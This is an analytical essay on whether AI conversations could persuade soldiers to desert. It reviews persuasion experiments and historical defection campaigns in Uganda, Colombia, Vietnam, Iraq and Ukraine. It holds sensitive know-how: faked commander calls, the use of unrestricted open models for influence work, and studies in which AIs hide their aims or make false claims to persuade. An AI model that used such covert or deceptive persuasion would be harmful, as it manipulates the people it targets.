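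Rempfer does not report that anyone left a post. If a Marine on a base in Bahrain believes the threat, he still has nowhere to go and no offer to accept, so he may simply take cover more often. In the terms used earlier, the threat is meant to raise *c*, the cost of fighting, but does not lower *k*, the cost of leaving. The messages do show that a group outside the regular military can reach troops in a war zone on their personal phones.

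An attacker can also impersonate the soldier's own side. On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers put a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky on a Ukrainian television channel's website. In it, he appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. The head did not sit properly on the body and the voice sounded wrong. Ukrainian officials had warned two weeks earlier that such a fake was coming, and Zelensky quickly dismissed it in a video of his own. Nobody has identified a unit that surrendered because of the fake.

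Anyone could make a much better fake today, but poor quality was only part of the problem. Soldiers normally learn of a surrender from their officers, who can check with headquarters, rather than from a website. A call in a familiar commander's voice to a lieutenant who has lost contact with headquarters would be more dangerous than any video of a president, because the lieutenant could not easily check it. A faked order relies on obedience rather than persuasion, so the most disciplined unit may be the most likely to follow it. Its effect may end when the real commander gets through, unless the unit has already given up its position or its weapons.

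### What states are buying and what they are using

So far these cases have involved human operators, automatic mass texts or a single fake video. Armed forces now want AI for such work, but most public evidence is about what they hope to buy. Biddle obtained a US Special Operations Command list of technology it wanted within five to seven years. The list included groups of AI agents with specialized roles that could "increase the scale of influence operations", because, according to the list, events online move too fast for human staff to keep up. A spokesman said that people would oversee any such system, and American law and policy generally forbid military propaganda aimed at Americans. The list is evidence that the command wanted such a system, but not that it had one or that one would work.

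Governments and their supporters have already used AI in propaganda, mainly to produce material for large audiences. Biddle cites a May 2024 report in which OpenAI described Russian, Chinese and Iranian groups using its tools in covert influence campaigns, none of them especially successful. Bern describes AI videos used in a war to show Russian gains that had not happened, but soldiers cannot ask a video questions. None of these reports describes a state running automated one-to-one conversations with enemy troops. A secret programme might not appear in them, though the other side would probably have noticed if it had emptied part of a front line.

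There is even less evidence on effects. Biddle cites a 2024 experiment in which AI-written propaganda was nearly as persuasive to Americans as real foreign propaganda. The models in that study were far weaker than those of 2026, so it probably understates how persuasive AI writing can now be. But it measured only whether readers agreed with a text the researchers gave them, not how many people would have found it on their own, let alone how many soldiers would have acted on it. In *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, Tucker (2026) reports US officials' warnings that AI will make it harder to tell what is true. Those warnings are forecasts, and they concern confusion more than defection.

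### Why some soldiers are out of reach

Phones give an attacker a way to reach soldiers, but they also put those soldiers in danger, so armies have strong reasons to take them away. In July 2026 the top US commander for the Middle East warned that videos posted by troops could help Iran aim its attacks. Stewart (2026) reported in *US military may require some troops in Mideast to surrender cell phones* that some troops might have to hand over their phones, and Reuters' *US troops may be ordered to surrender phones* (2026) specifically mentions personnel in Jordan.

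Phones can also reveal where soldiers are without anyone posting a video. The Financial Times' *US military smartphones targeted through roaming and ad tech* (2026) reports that telecoms data showed a wave of attempts to locate particular phones on Gulf networks before the Iran war and in its early days. Experts thought the attempts looked coordinated, and officials in the Gulf suspected Iran or its allies. A US official denied that phone tracking had played a significant part in attacks on American forces. Even so, the suspicion gives commanders another reason to take soldiers' phones away, whether or not they have thought about persuasion.

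Phone bans do not always work. Russia's parliament voted in 2019 to forbid smartphones for soldiers on duty, yet on New Year's Day 2023 a Ukrainian strike killed at least 89 Russian soldiers in the occupied town of Makiivka, and Russia's defence ministry blamed their use of banned phones. A former CIA official quoted in the Financial Times says US government employees often carry their own smartphones instead of, or as well as, their secure work phones.

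Even a soldier who keeps his phone may have no signal. Jamming can block it near the front, and a government can cut off whole regions. Since 2025 Russian authorities have repeatedly shut down mobile internet in parts of the country, usually citing the threat of drones. Leaflets and radio, such as Ukraine's surrender broadcasts, can reach soldiers without a phone signal. In June 2026 Russia's defence ministry described drones that dropped leaflets on Ukrainian soldiers while playing recorded appeals, according to Lenta.ru. But an attacker who relies on such methods can't hold a conversation with the soldiers.

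As a result, the soldiers who are easiest to reach are often not the most likely to leave. A conscript in barracks or a mechanic far behind the front has a charged phone and free time, but less reason to run than an infantryman who has spent three months in a trench and may have no phone. Both can be reached on leave, in hospital and during training abroad, when it is also easier to walk away. An attacker can also try to reach soldiers through their families, who are seldom subject to phone bans and whom the soldiers already trust.

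Suspicion limits contact even where the technology works. Rempfer mentions a US Navy notice telling sailors to "beware of dating or other apps" that encourage them to share personal details. *That’s not a real soldier* (Shane, 2025) describes a veterans' group that warned troops and families about AI fakes with a video in which every person was computer-generated. Such warnings may make soldiers ignore honest strangers as well as dishonest ones, leaving an attacker with fewer replies.

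Some of the replies may not come from soldiers. *Pentagon wants to use AI-generated ‘personalities’ for decoy cellphones* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has asked companies for decoy phones that imitate real people to fool enemy AI. These phones are also only planned, and they are meant for deception in general. If they could answer messages, though, an attacker's system might spend weeks trying to build trust with a decoy and wrongly record a success.

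An attacker can get more replies by lying about who he is, as the researchers in Latvia did. Someone posing as a lonely woman or a fellow soldier can draw a man away from his post for an evening. But to offer him safe passage across the lines, the attacker must admit to speaking for the enemy, and the soldier then learns that he has been deceived from the start. An attacker who is honest from the first message avoids this problem but will probably get fewer replies. He may do better with soldiers who already want to surrender, since they have a reason to look for the enemy themselves, but they are also the soldiers who least need persuading.

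These losses multiply. Suppose an attacker buys 10,000 records and half are out of date. If three in five of the remaining soldiers have a phone and a signal, 3,000 receive the message. At the reply rate in Chen and colleagues' advertising trial, about 27 would start a conversation, compared with 88 in the earlier example.

Because sending messages costs almost nothing, the attacker can try again every week. A soldier who has ignored nine messages may answer the tenth after a friend is killed or his leave is cancelled. But each round gives his officers another chance to notice the campaign and warn the unit.

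## What conversations with AI have been shown to change

Nobody has tested what an AI could talk a soldier into once he answers a message. But researchers have tested whether AI systems can change what civilians think, buy or do, in experiments with more than 100,000 people. Most participants lived in Britain and took part online for pay.

### Getting people to act

The best evidence on whether conversations with AI change what people do comes from petition experiments that Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues ran with 14,779 UK adults in September 2025 and March 2026. They gave each person one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. An AI then spent about seven minutes trying to get the person to sign, with instructions not to reveal this aim. A control group instead chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, such as recycling.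 To sign, people had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the campaign.

The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also raised donations to the organization behind the petition by about 5% of a bonus worth between 50p and £4. The effect was weaker on a duller task, in which people could earn money for the organization by clicking on the screen up to 100 times. Those who had talked with the persuasive AI clicked only 2.3 more times on average, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the petition on child poverty. The AI's influence may shrink as an action demands more effort, but one clicking task is weak evidence for this.

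The researchers also compared 15 combinations of AI model and instructions in the first experiment, and eight persuasive strategies in the second. The versions that changed opinions most did not reliably collect the most signatures. The correlations between the two effects were 0.05 and 0.18, neither distinguishable from zero, which suggests that changing minds and prompting action are different processes. The version that concentrated on facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures, although it still raised the signing rate by 16.2 points. A version free to combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. With so few versions to compare, the researchers could have missed a modest correlation, but an AI's success at changing opinions is still a poor guide to how many people it can get to act.

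Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signatures came mostly from people who did. Political scientists call the first process persuasion and the second mobilization. Supporters already agree, so they need only a reason to act now.

So in an army, a soldier who already wants to leave is a more likely target than a loyal one. But many such soldiers would have left anyway, so a campaign might only bring their departure forward by a few weeks. The finding about supporters also comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, so it needs repeating.

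Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues point out that they paid people for their attention and that the actions required little of them. They suspect the main obstacle outside a survey is getting people to have the conversation, since all eight strategies worked about equally well once people were talking.

Donations are a second measure of action. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared an AI with canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children. On average, people who talked with the AI gave about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had a neutral chat, and those who talked with a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

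### Changing minds with a flood of claims

Experiments on opinion are larger and show more about how the persuasion works. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement before and after talking with an AI that argued for one side. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and one with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. This is the strongest evidence that a chatbot could persuade better than a leaflet with the same arguments.

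Bigger models were only slightly more persuasive, with ten times as much computing power in training adding about 1.6 percentage points. Instructions and additional training mattered more. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive. Using this model to choose replies raised the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat a version of GPT-4o. An army would therefore not need a leading company's best system, and could avoid the limits that developers place on their own models.

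The most persuasive versions made the most factual claims, but a smaller share of their claims were true. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Accuracy apparently drops because a model that has to produce many claims runs out of true ones. The false claims did not seem to be what made the model persuasive, since a model that researchers told to make things up persuaded no better than before.

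The number of claims also seems to explain why AI is more persuasive than people. In experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, champion debaters took about a minute and a half to write each reply, which averaged about 54 words, while the AI replied almost instantly with 294. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the debaters. A soldier at the front with a weak signal and only a few minutes free may not read 300-word replies, so much of the AI's advantage could disappear there. It would be more likely to persist in a barracks or a hospital.

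Participants were also bad at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that their partner had lied. But they were discussing national policy, which most of them knew little about. A soldier can check some claims for himself. If the AI tells him that the neighboring company has gone home but he can hear it firing, he has good reason to doubt what the AI says about safe passage.

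Similar effects appeared during real elections. Olejnik describes experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which short AI conversations changed voters' preferences more than video advertisements typically do. The effect weakened when the researchers told the AI to avoid factual claims.

### How much personal data adds

Studies disagree about whether an AI persuades better when it has information about the person it is talking to. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that messages ChatGPT had matched to the reader's psychological profile had more influence than generic ones, across seven small studies with 1,788 people in total.

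A debate experiment seemed to show an even larger effect. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated social and political questions with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and party. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher than when they debated a human who lacked them.

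That comparison mixes the effect of the data with the effect of the AI. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the details isolates the effect of the data. The original paper also reported a significant difference between those two, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) traced it to a calculation error. The corrected estimate is 48.7% higher odds with the details (margin of error from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher), so the data may have helped a great deal or not at all. On topics where people tend to hold strong opinions, even the comparison with human debaters showed no significant difference.

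Larger studies that compared personalized with non-personalized persuasion have found that personalization has a small effect or none. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on nine further personal and political details. Personalization increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points on average, and no method added more than one point. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, note that tailoring political messages to demographic details made them no more persuasive in their own experiment, but warn that newer models might do better.

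Tailoring can even make an AI less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people read an expert recommendation about a flood barrier in an invented city and then talked with an AI that argued against it. The AI always made the same arguments, but it was about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale when it explained them through the person's job or hobby. Praise and emojis reduced persuasion by about as much. Using both approaches together left persuasion roughly where it was with neither, and neither approach detectably changed people's decisions. Similarly, in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), changing a chatbot's style in conversations about charity changed how much people trusted it but didn't consistently change what they gave. So a soldier may come to like a chatbot without doing what it asks.

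Tailoring a message to the wrong kind of person can make it less persuasive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested short charity appeals on two groups of about 650 people. Correct tailoring helped in one experiment, and incorrect tailoring hurt in the other. An attacker working from an old list would often tailor messages incorrectly.

Differences in study design explain much of the disagreement. Some studies compared a personalized AI with a human, while others compared it with the same AI without personal data. Matz and colleagues used psychological traits, while several of the studies that found little effect used demographic details, which people may not care about. The format probably also matters. Personal data can improve a fixed message, which cannot otherwise adapt to its reader, but it has less to add when a chatbot can ask what is wrong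 and respond to the answer.

This makes the lists that brokers sell less useful for persuading soldiers than they look. But the lists leave out recent personal grievances, and none of these experiments gave an AI that kind of information. An AI that had it might be far more persuasive than one given a soldier's age and religion.

### Manipulation and concealment

An enemy would have no reason to keep to honest argument, so it matters whether manipulation works better. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason. It reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, investing and health supplements. Two groups of participants talked to versions of Google's Gemini 3 Pro that had the same hidden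 goal. One version was told to use tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency, and the other was told not to deceive anyone. A third group read cards that favoured one side instead of talking to an AI.

In the policy conversations, the first version used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies and the second in 8.8%, but they were equally effective, and both were more effective than the cards. The first version did better on one measure of belief in the investing conversations and on another in the health conversations, but it had no clear advantage in getting people to act.

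People were somewhat less likely to change their minds or actions when the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and somewhat more likely when it disparaged other groups or made them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the AI may have turned to fear when it was already failing to persuade. Still, they give little reason to expect that threats like those American troops received in the Gulf would work.

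Talking with the AI changed some actions but not others. It made people more willing to sign a policy petition but did not detectably change donations. It also made them more willing to stake a bonus on an investment plan, but it changed neither of the actions measured in the health experiments, where the model's built-in safeguards may have limited its influence. Participants in India differed from those in Britain and America in 22 of 24 comparisons, so percentages from British volunteers are a poor guide to what Russian or Iranian conscripts would do.

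An AI can be less persuasive when it has to hide its aim. In Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 people chose an e-book from a large catalogue in which the researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people picked one, compared with 61.2% with an AI instructed to promote them. When the AI was also told to conceal the promotion, the figure fell to 40.7%. The concealing AI described sponsored and other books more evenly and tailored its pitch less to the reader, which seems to account for much of the drop. Concealment also lowered the researchers' score for how well people identified the promoted books, from 17.9% to 9.5%.

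Openness reduced the AI's influence much less. When the researchers warned people and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5% still chose one, which is not significantly below 61.2%. This result may not apply to an enemy who identifies himself, because soldiers have more to fear from an enemy than customers do from a bookseller. After the researchers revealed the purpose of the experiment, about 5% of those who had talked with a persuasive AI gave up their book for a dollar they had earlier refused. Soldiers who discover an enemy behind a friendly conversation would probably react more strongly.

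The AI also gained a good deal by describing the other books in lukewarm terms, which is easy to do with books nobody has read. A soldier knows his own unit far better than the AI does, but he knows little about life as a prisoner or deserter, so he may be easier to influence there.

### Weeks and months later

A soldier who decides to leave may have no chance to do so until the following month. In the study of 19 models, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues questioned some people again after a month and found that between 36% and 42% of the change in opinion remained. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size, typically after ten months. By then, the effect of the human persuaders had become too small to detect. The two studies used different models and issues, but both suggest that a single conversation loses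 most of its effect before many soldiers could act on it.

An attacker could try to solve this by staying in touch with a soldier. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say that repeated conversations and actions costing more than £1 still need testing. They also note that all their persuaders were strangers and that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective. An AI that has talked with a soldier for six months might no longer count as a stranger.

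Some people do keep talking to chatbots for that long. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with distinct personalities, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of these, 108 had given up chatbots. Lasting companionship with a chatbot was associated with lower well-being, which the study links to users spending less time with other people. If a chatbot had the same effect on a soldier, it could weaken the friendships that help keep him in his unit, even before it mentioned desertion. But the study did not assign people to use chatbots, so the association may arise because lonely people use them more.

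People do not automatically become attached to chatbots. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reviews earlier work, including a 2021 study in which people had seven short chats with a bot over three weeks. Over time, they liked it less and told it less, though that bot was much cruder than today's. In a later four-week study with ChatGPT, people who spent longer talking with it were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but these links were small. None of this research tested persuasion, so nobody knows whether months of conversation would enable an AI to persuade someone to take a serious risk, or whether the person would grow bored or suspicious first.

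### From a petition to a desertion

Results on AI persuasion depend heavily on the setting. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) attribute about three quarters of the variation between studies comparing AI with humans to real differences rather than chance. War differs from these experiments in several ways, some of which would make persuasion easier and others harder.

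The risk of death can make a soldier more or less likely to defect. A conscript in a quiet barracks is safer where he is, and a soldier who would have to cross a minefield to leave has a strong reason to ignore the chatbot. But a soldier with orders to join tomorrow's assault may think he is more likely to die if he stays. That is a stronger motive to act than anyone has for signing a petition, so the experiments may understate how much a conversation could influence him.

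The threat of punishment deters soldiers from leaving and from talking to an AI at all. Nobody in these studies risked prison for signing a petition or a beating for answering a message. The threat deters soldiers less when they think they will not be caught, as many Ukrainian deserters apparently do.

Loyalty to comrades also discourages defection in most units. A soldier who leaves a platoon of thirty adds to the watches of twenty-nine friends, whereas signing a petition lets nobody down. Loyalty would help a persuader if the group wanted to leave together, but that would require winning over the group, and all these experiments dealt with one person at a time.

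An enemy source probably reduces the effect of AI persuasion more than anything else. Participants in the experiments had little reason to think that their partner wished them harm. Knowing that the persuader is a machine may matter less. People who debated GPT-4 correctly guessed that it was an AI about three times in four, and Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that those who thought they faced an AI moved further towards its side. No experiment has tested an AI that openly speaks for an army attacking the listener.

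Participants could sign right after the conversation, but the effect on a soldier may also fade before he can act, unless the conversation happens on a night when he has both a reason and a way to leave.

The 19.7 points from the petition experiment should therefore not be applied to an army. The earlier estimate, that one in five soldiers who talked with the AI would leave, implicitly assumed that desertion is as easy to prompt as a signature. A calculation with invented numbers gives a better idea of the range. Suppose a conversation raises the share of people who sign from 30% to 50%. The odds of signing rise from 3:7 to 1:1, a factor of about 2.3. Now assume, generously, that a conversation multiplies a soldier's odds of leaving that month by the same factor. A 1% chance of leaving would become about 2.3%, and a 20% chance would become about 37%.

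If the 27 soldiers who start a conversation in the previous section are all as settled as the first soldier, the campaign gains less than one extra departure, compared with four or five if they are all as close to leaving as the second. The higher figure may be nearer the truth, because soldiers who answer are probably closer to leaving than those who ignore the message, but only if talking to an enemy is as persuasive as the conversations with a stranger about pigs were.

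## Radio, leaflets and amnesties that drew fighters out

Armed people have risked their lives to leave their groups after hearing a message, and two studies give good evidence that the message was the reason. Both studies cover rebel groups and broadcasts that gave every listener the same words. Governments usually appeal to fighters while also attacking them, so those who leave may be fleeing the attacks. To separate the two causes, the studies use factors such as hills and rain, which affected who heard the message but had little else to do with the war.

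### Hills and radio signals in central Africa

The Lord's Resistance Army (LRA) is a rebel group that Joseph Kony formed in northern Uganda in the late 1980s. It abducted children to fill its ranks and killed people it suspected of wanting to leave. After Uganda offered an amnesty in 2000, two local radio stations began programmes in which parents told their children they would be forgiven. Former fighters also spoke on air, which showed that they were alive and free. A military offensive in 2008 scattered the group across the borderlands of three neighbouring countries. The United Nations and the American charity Invisible Children then helped more stations broadcast such programmes, which also explained where fighters could safely surrender.

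Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2018), in *The Reach of Radio*, divided the region into squares about 14 kilometres wide and calculated how many minutes of these programmes reached each square in each year from 2008 to 2015. They compared squares equally far from a mast, because stations might open where violence is worst, which would make comparing near squares with far ones misleading. Reception can still differ between equally distant squares because hills block the signal to some of them, and the hills have nothing to do with the war. The researchers also compared each square with itself in other years, which removes the effect of anything permanent about the place. Music, news and religious programmes from the same stations had no effect on the conflict, which suggests that the appeals themselves mattered.

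About 20 extra minutes of radio appeals a day raised the number of people returning by 1% and cut deaths by 3%. A little airtime had almost no effect, but more than an hour a day raised returns by 6% and cut deaths by almost 15%.

The 2018 working paper credited the broadcasts with 520 of the 2,073 returns on record. The published version, *The Reach of Radio* (Armand, Atwell and Gomes, 2020), still finds that the appeals increased defections and reduced violence. *Rebel radio* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of that article, gives a much lower total of 297 returns, or one in seven instead of one in four. The estimate of deaths prevented also fell, from more than 2,200 to about 1,151. The lower figures are the ones to use. The 297 returns amount to about three people a month, though the force was small and had no more than 200 fighters by 2018.

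The 2,073 people include captives as well as fighters, so not all of them were soldiers who changed their minds. Invisible Children, a charity that had supported the broadcasts, also helped run the database that recorded the returns. The researchers also found a fall in deaths in two other databases, but those did not record returns.

Even if the radio estimate is right, most people left for other reasons. LRA Crisis Tracker's *Tracking Joseph Kony* attributes a 75% drop in the group's fighting force over six years to defection campaigns and to Ugandan and American military operations. Two of Kony's eldest sons, who ran his logistics and operations, defected in 2021 and 2022 after quarrels with their father, according to Invisible Children's *The LRA's Final Chapter* (2025).

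The broadcasts mostly brought people out alone or in pairs. More airtime did not noticeably increase departures by groups of three or more, although 94% of former members surveyed in northern Congo had heard others in the group discussing the broadcasts. Members seem to have shared the news and then decided alone, which is understandable because the group killed people for disloyalty.

### Football nights in Colombia

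The Colombian study can show what happened day by day. The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC) were a guerrilla army that had fought the government since the 1960s. From 2003, the government offered money, education and protection from the FARC to any member who walked into a government building. Few did so at first. In January 2005 the government began broadcasting short appeals during the national football team's matches, which the guerrillas also followed, including one that told the listener his mother was waiting for him at home.

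*Peacefully Demobilizing Rebels* (Aparicio, Jetter and Parsons, 2023) compared daily surrenders across all 1,122 Colombian municipalities between 2003 and 2016. Surrenders rose on the day after football matches that carried appeals to surrender. Football authorities set the match dates without regard to the war. Surrenders did not rise after the 33 matches played before the appeals began, so football alone is unlikely to explain the increase.

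Kick-off times provide another test. Guerrillas usually had free time in the early evening, so more of them would have heard matches that started between 4 and 6 p.m. These matches led to 8.3 extra surrenders across the country, compared with 6.5 after other matches.

The researchers also used rain as a test, because it weakens radio and television signals. Fewer guerrillas surrendered the next day in places where it rained harder during an early-evening match, but rain on days without a match made no such difference. The test is imprecise because the records show where a guerrilla surrendered, not where he had been listening. Nearly 3,000 surrendered in the capital, Bogotá, and many of them had probably come from elsewhere.

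On an average day, about 3.2 FARC members surrendered. The study's main estimate is that 7.6 more did so on the day after a match. The figure in its introduction is eleven more, but that is probably the total for such a day, since 3.2 plus 7.6 is 10.8.

In 2010 the government's advertising agency replaced the family appeals with cheerful ones about national unity, in which soldiers invited guerrillas to watch the football with them. The practical offer stayed the same. The family appeals had brought in about nine extra people after each match, while the unity appeals had no detectable effect. When the team lost unexpectedly during the family campaign, about 35 extra people surrendered the next day, but wins produced no increase.

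Aparicio and colleagues explain this with a model of a guerrilla who chooses between two lives. Staying is worth *R*. Going home is worth *vF* − *L*, where *F* is what he expects from family life, *L* is the cost and danger of leaving, and *v* is how much family life matters to him that day. He leaves when

*v* > (*R* + *L*) / *F*

The value of *v* changes from day to day. A reminder of his mother raises its average, and sadness makes it vary more, so it is more likely to be high enough for him to leave. Suppose *R* = 6, *L* = 4 and *F* = 5, so that *v* must exceed 2. If *v* is normally distributed with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of one third, his chance of leaving on an ordinary day is about 1 in 740. A family message that raises the average to 1.2 increases that chance to 1 in 120. If he is also sad and the standard deviation rises to 0.4, it becomes 1 in 44. If an amnesty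 then cuts *L* from 4 to 3, it becomes 1 in 15. These numbers are invented to illustrate why a message and a safe way out can achieve much more together than either could alone.

The contrast between the two campaigns has other possible explanations. By 2010 the guerrillas who were easiest to persuade may already have left, and from 2012 the FARC was negotiating peace with the government, which gave the rest a reason to wait. The researchers therefore looked for the same pattern without football. They found about seven extra surrenders after family holidays such as Mother's Day, but only where the weather was unusually cold, which they treat as a sign of low spirits. Other holidays had no such effect. Cold weather is a very indirect measure of sadness, so this is only weak support for their explanation.

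Aparicio and colleagues estimate that the appeals persuaded more than 1,000 guerrillas to leave. This assumes that all 143 matches with appeals had the average effect, but they also say that only the family appeals worked. If nine extra people left after each of the 67 matches with family appeals, the total is about 600. Either total is between 4% and 7% of the 16,172 individual surrenders in those years. The method counts only people who left within a day or two, so it misses anyone the messages persuaded more slowly. It may also count some who would have left a few weeks later anyway.

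The previous section assumed that a conversation would multiply a soldier's odds of leaving that month by about 2.3. A family appeal raised surrenders nearly fourfold, but mainly for one day. It added nine surrenders to the nearly 100 that would have happened that month anyway, a rise of about 9%. Many guerrillas never heard the appeals, whereas the calculation concerned soldiers who had started to talk, but even with that difference the factor of 2.3 looks generous.

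### Leaflets in Vietnam and the Gulf

Evidence from larger wars is weaker, because researchers had no natural experiment to separate the effect of the messages from that of the fighting. South Vietnam started the Chieu Hoi ("Open Arms") programme in 1963, with American support. Leaflets, loudspeakers and radio promised communist fighters good treatment, training and help with resettlement. By the early 1970s, official counts put the number of defectors at nearly 200,000.

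South Vietnamese officials counted the defectors, and both they and their American backers wanted the programme to look successful. The government also paid rewards for bringing people in, which gave some an incentive to pass civilians off as guerrillas. The count peaked in 1969, when the guerrillas were recovering from heavy losses in the Tet Offensive and the government was retaking much of the countryside. A guerrilla who came in that year may have read a leaflet, but he had also seen many comrades die, and the government might now control his home village.

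In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition dropped about 29 million leaflets on Iraqi troops and took more than 80,000 prisoners. American psychological operations staff reported that nearly all the prisoners they questioned had seen a leaflet and that about 70% said it had influenced their decision to surrender. The same staff had produced the leaflets, and prisoners have good reason to tell their captors what they want to hear.

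Those prisoners had also endured more than five weeks of bombing, often with little food or water. Some leaflets warned a unit that bombers were about to attack it, and the bombers then came. This probably made the next leaflet more believable, but it also makes it impossible to say how much the leaflets would have achieved without the bombing.

The LRA research suggests how far such surveys can mislead. In the survey of former members in northern Congo, 67% said that broadcasts had influenced their decision to leave, but according to the published estimate, broadcasts caused only about 14% of returns. Both can be true, since a message can influence people who would have left without it. The groups also differ, so the same ratio may not apply to Iraq. Still, the 70% figure is weak evidence of how many Iraqis would have kept fighting without the leaflets.

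### Ukraine's hotline and its radio stations

Ukraine's "I Want to Live" surrender service is the closest existing counterpart to an AI campaign, because Russian soldiers can reply, either by phone or through the messaging app Telegram. *Over 220 Russian soldiers surrender through 'I want to live' hotline* (Ostiller, 2024) reports that Ukraine's military intelligence agency opened the 24-hour service in September 2022.

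Most of the figures for Ukraine's surrender hotline come from its own spokesman. Good Morning America's *Ukraine offers Russian soldiers a hotline to surrender* gives an early count of more than a million calls, texts and website visits, but only about 4,000 requests to surrender. UNN's *More than 220 Russian servicemen surrendered by calling the hotline* reports that more than 220 soldiers had surrendered through the service by December 2023, about three a week. Its ten operators and a chatbot had received more than 26,000 calls and messages. UNN's *More than 300 Russian soldiers surrendered by calling the hotline* gives a later count of just over 300 surrenders from more than 30,000 requests.

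About 1% of contacts therefore ended in a surrender, though many contacts came from relatives, and some soldiers probably wrote more than once. The Kyiv Independent's *Nearly 10,000 Russian soldiers surrender via I Want to Live hotline* confused the two numbers. Its correction says that nearly 10,000 people had contacted the service, and that nobody knew how many had surrendered.

The service also publishes totals for all Russian prisoners, most of whom may never have contacted it. At the end of 2025 it counted more than 10,000 since the start of the full-scale invasion, with 60 to 90 arriving in a typical week, according to ArmyInform's *On average, 60 to 90 Russian servicemen surrender every week* (2025). If the hotline still brought in about three a week, it accounted for one in every 20 to 30 prisoners. Some of the soldiers who used it would probably have surrendered anyway, and the service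 may have helped them mainly by reducing their risk of being shot on the way.

The number of prisoners peaked at 350 a week in August 2024. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Ukrainian project says every seventh search request for missing Russian soldier* (2026) recounts that Ukraine attacked Russia's Kursk region that month and Russia sent conscripts there. An offensive that surrounds inexperienced troops can lead to many captures even without a hotline.

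Ukraine has since made its surrender procedures more elaborate. Drones can meet a soldier and lead him to Ukrainian lines, and Noviny.sk's *Keď sa objaví dron, nemusí útočiť* (2026) describes an animated video that explains the procedure. But Ukraine cannot control what happens to him later. Since 2022, Russia has treated voluntary surrender as a separate crime, punishable by up to 15 years in prison, according to *«Хочу жить»* (2026), an investigation by the Russian-language site Komandiry Provala. ArmyInform reports that Russia had recovered slightly more than 6,000 prisoners through exchanges by the end of 2025. At least 237 of them died or went missing after Russia sent them back to the front.

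Ukraine's special forces also run the surrender radio stations mentioned earlier. Meduza reported in November 2026 that the work began in 2024, when the forces set out to jam a Russian propaganda station and replace its programmes. At first the stations broadcast only appeals and messages about the futility of the war, but later they added music to attract listeners. The serviceman in charge of one station describes its tone as "drowsily nostalgic" and wants listeners to miss home and lose hope. A similar combination seems to have worked in Colombia.

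The stations used to play mostly AI-generated songs but have replaced most of them with well-known Russian ones, many of them antiwar. Meduza doesn't say why, but a song a man knew before the war is more likely to make him homesick. The report gives no count of surrenders, so nobody outside the programme can tell whether the stations work.

### What an AI could copy and what it would have to fake

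In the successful campaigns in both central Africa and Colombia, listeners heard from or about their families, learned how to leave safely and could receive amnesty. Many LRA members had never chosen to join. In Colombia, the appeals worked best when people were already sad. An AI could reproduce some of these conditions better than radio could, but others depend on people or governments.

An AI system could explain the practical steps to far more soldiers than ten operators can, but it would have to be accurate. In the experiments described earlier, AI systems became less truthful when they made more claims. One wrong answer about a safe route could kill the soldier who relied on it, and news of his death would discourage others from defecting.

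An AI's clearest advantage over radio is timing. The Colombian government could use football to reach the whole country on one sad evening, but broadcasts can't be timed to most personal crises. A soldier might write to an AI an hour after a friend's death or a call from his wife. A Colombian guerrilla could act at such a moment by walking into the nearest government building, while a Russian soldier may have to wait days for a drone before he can surrender.

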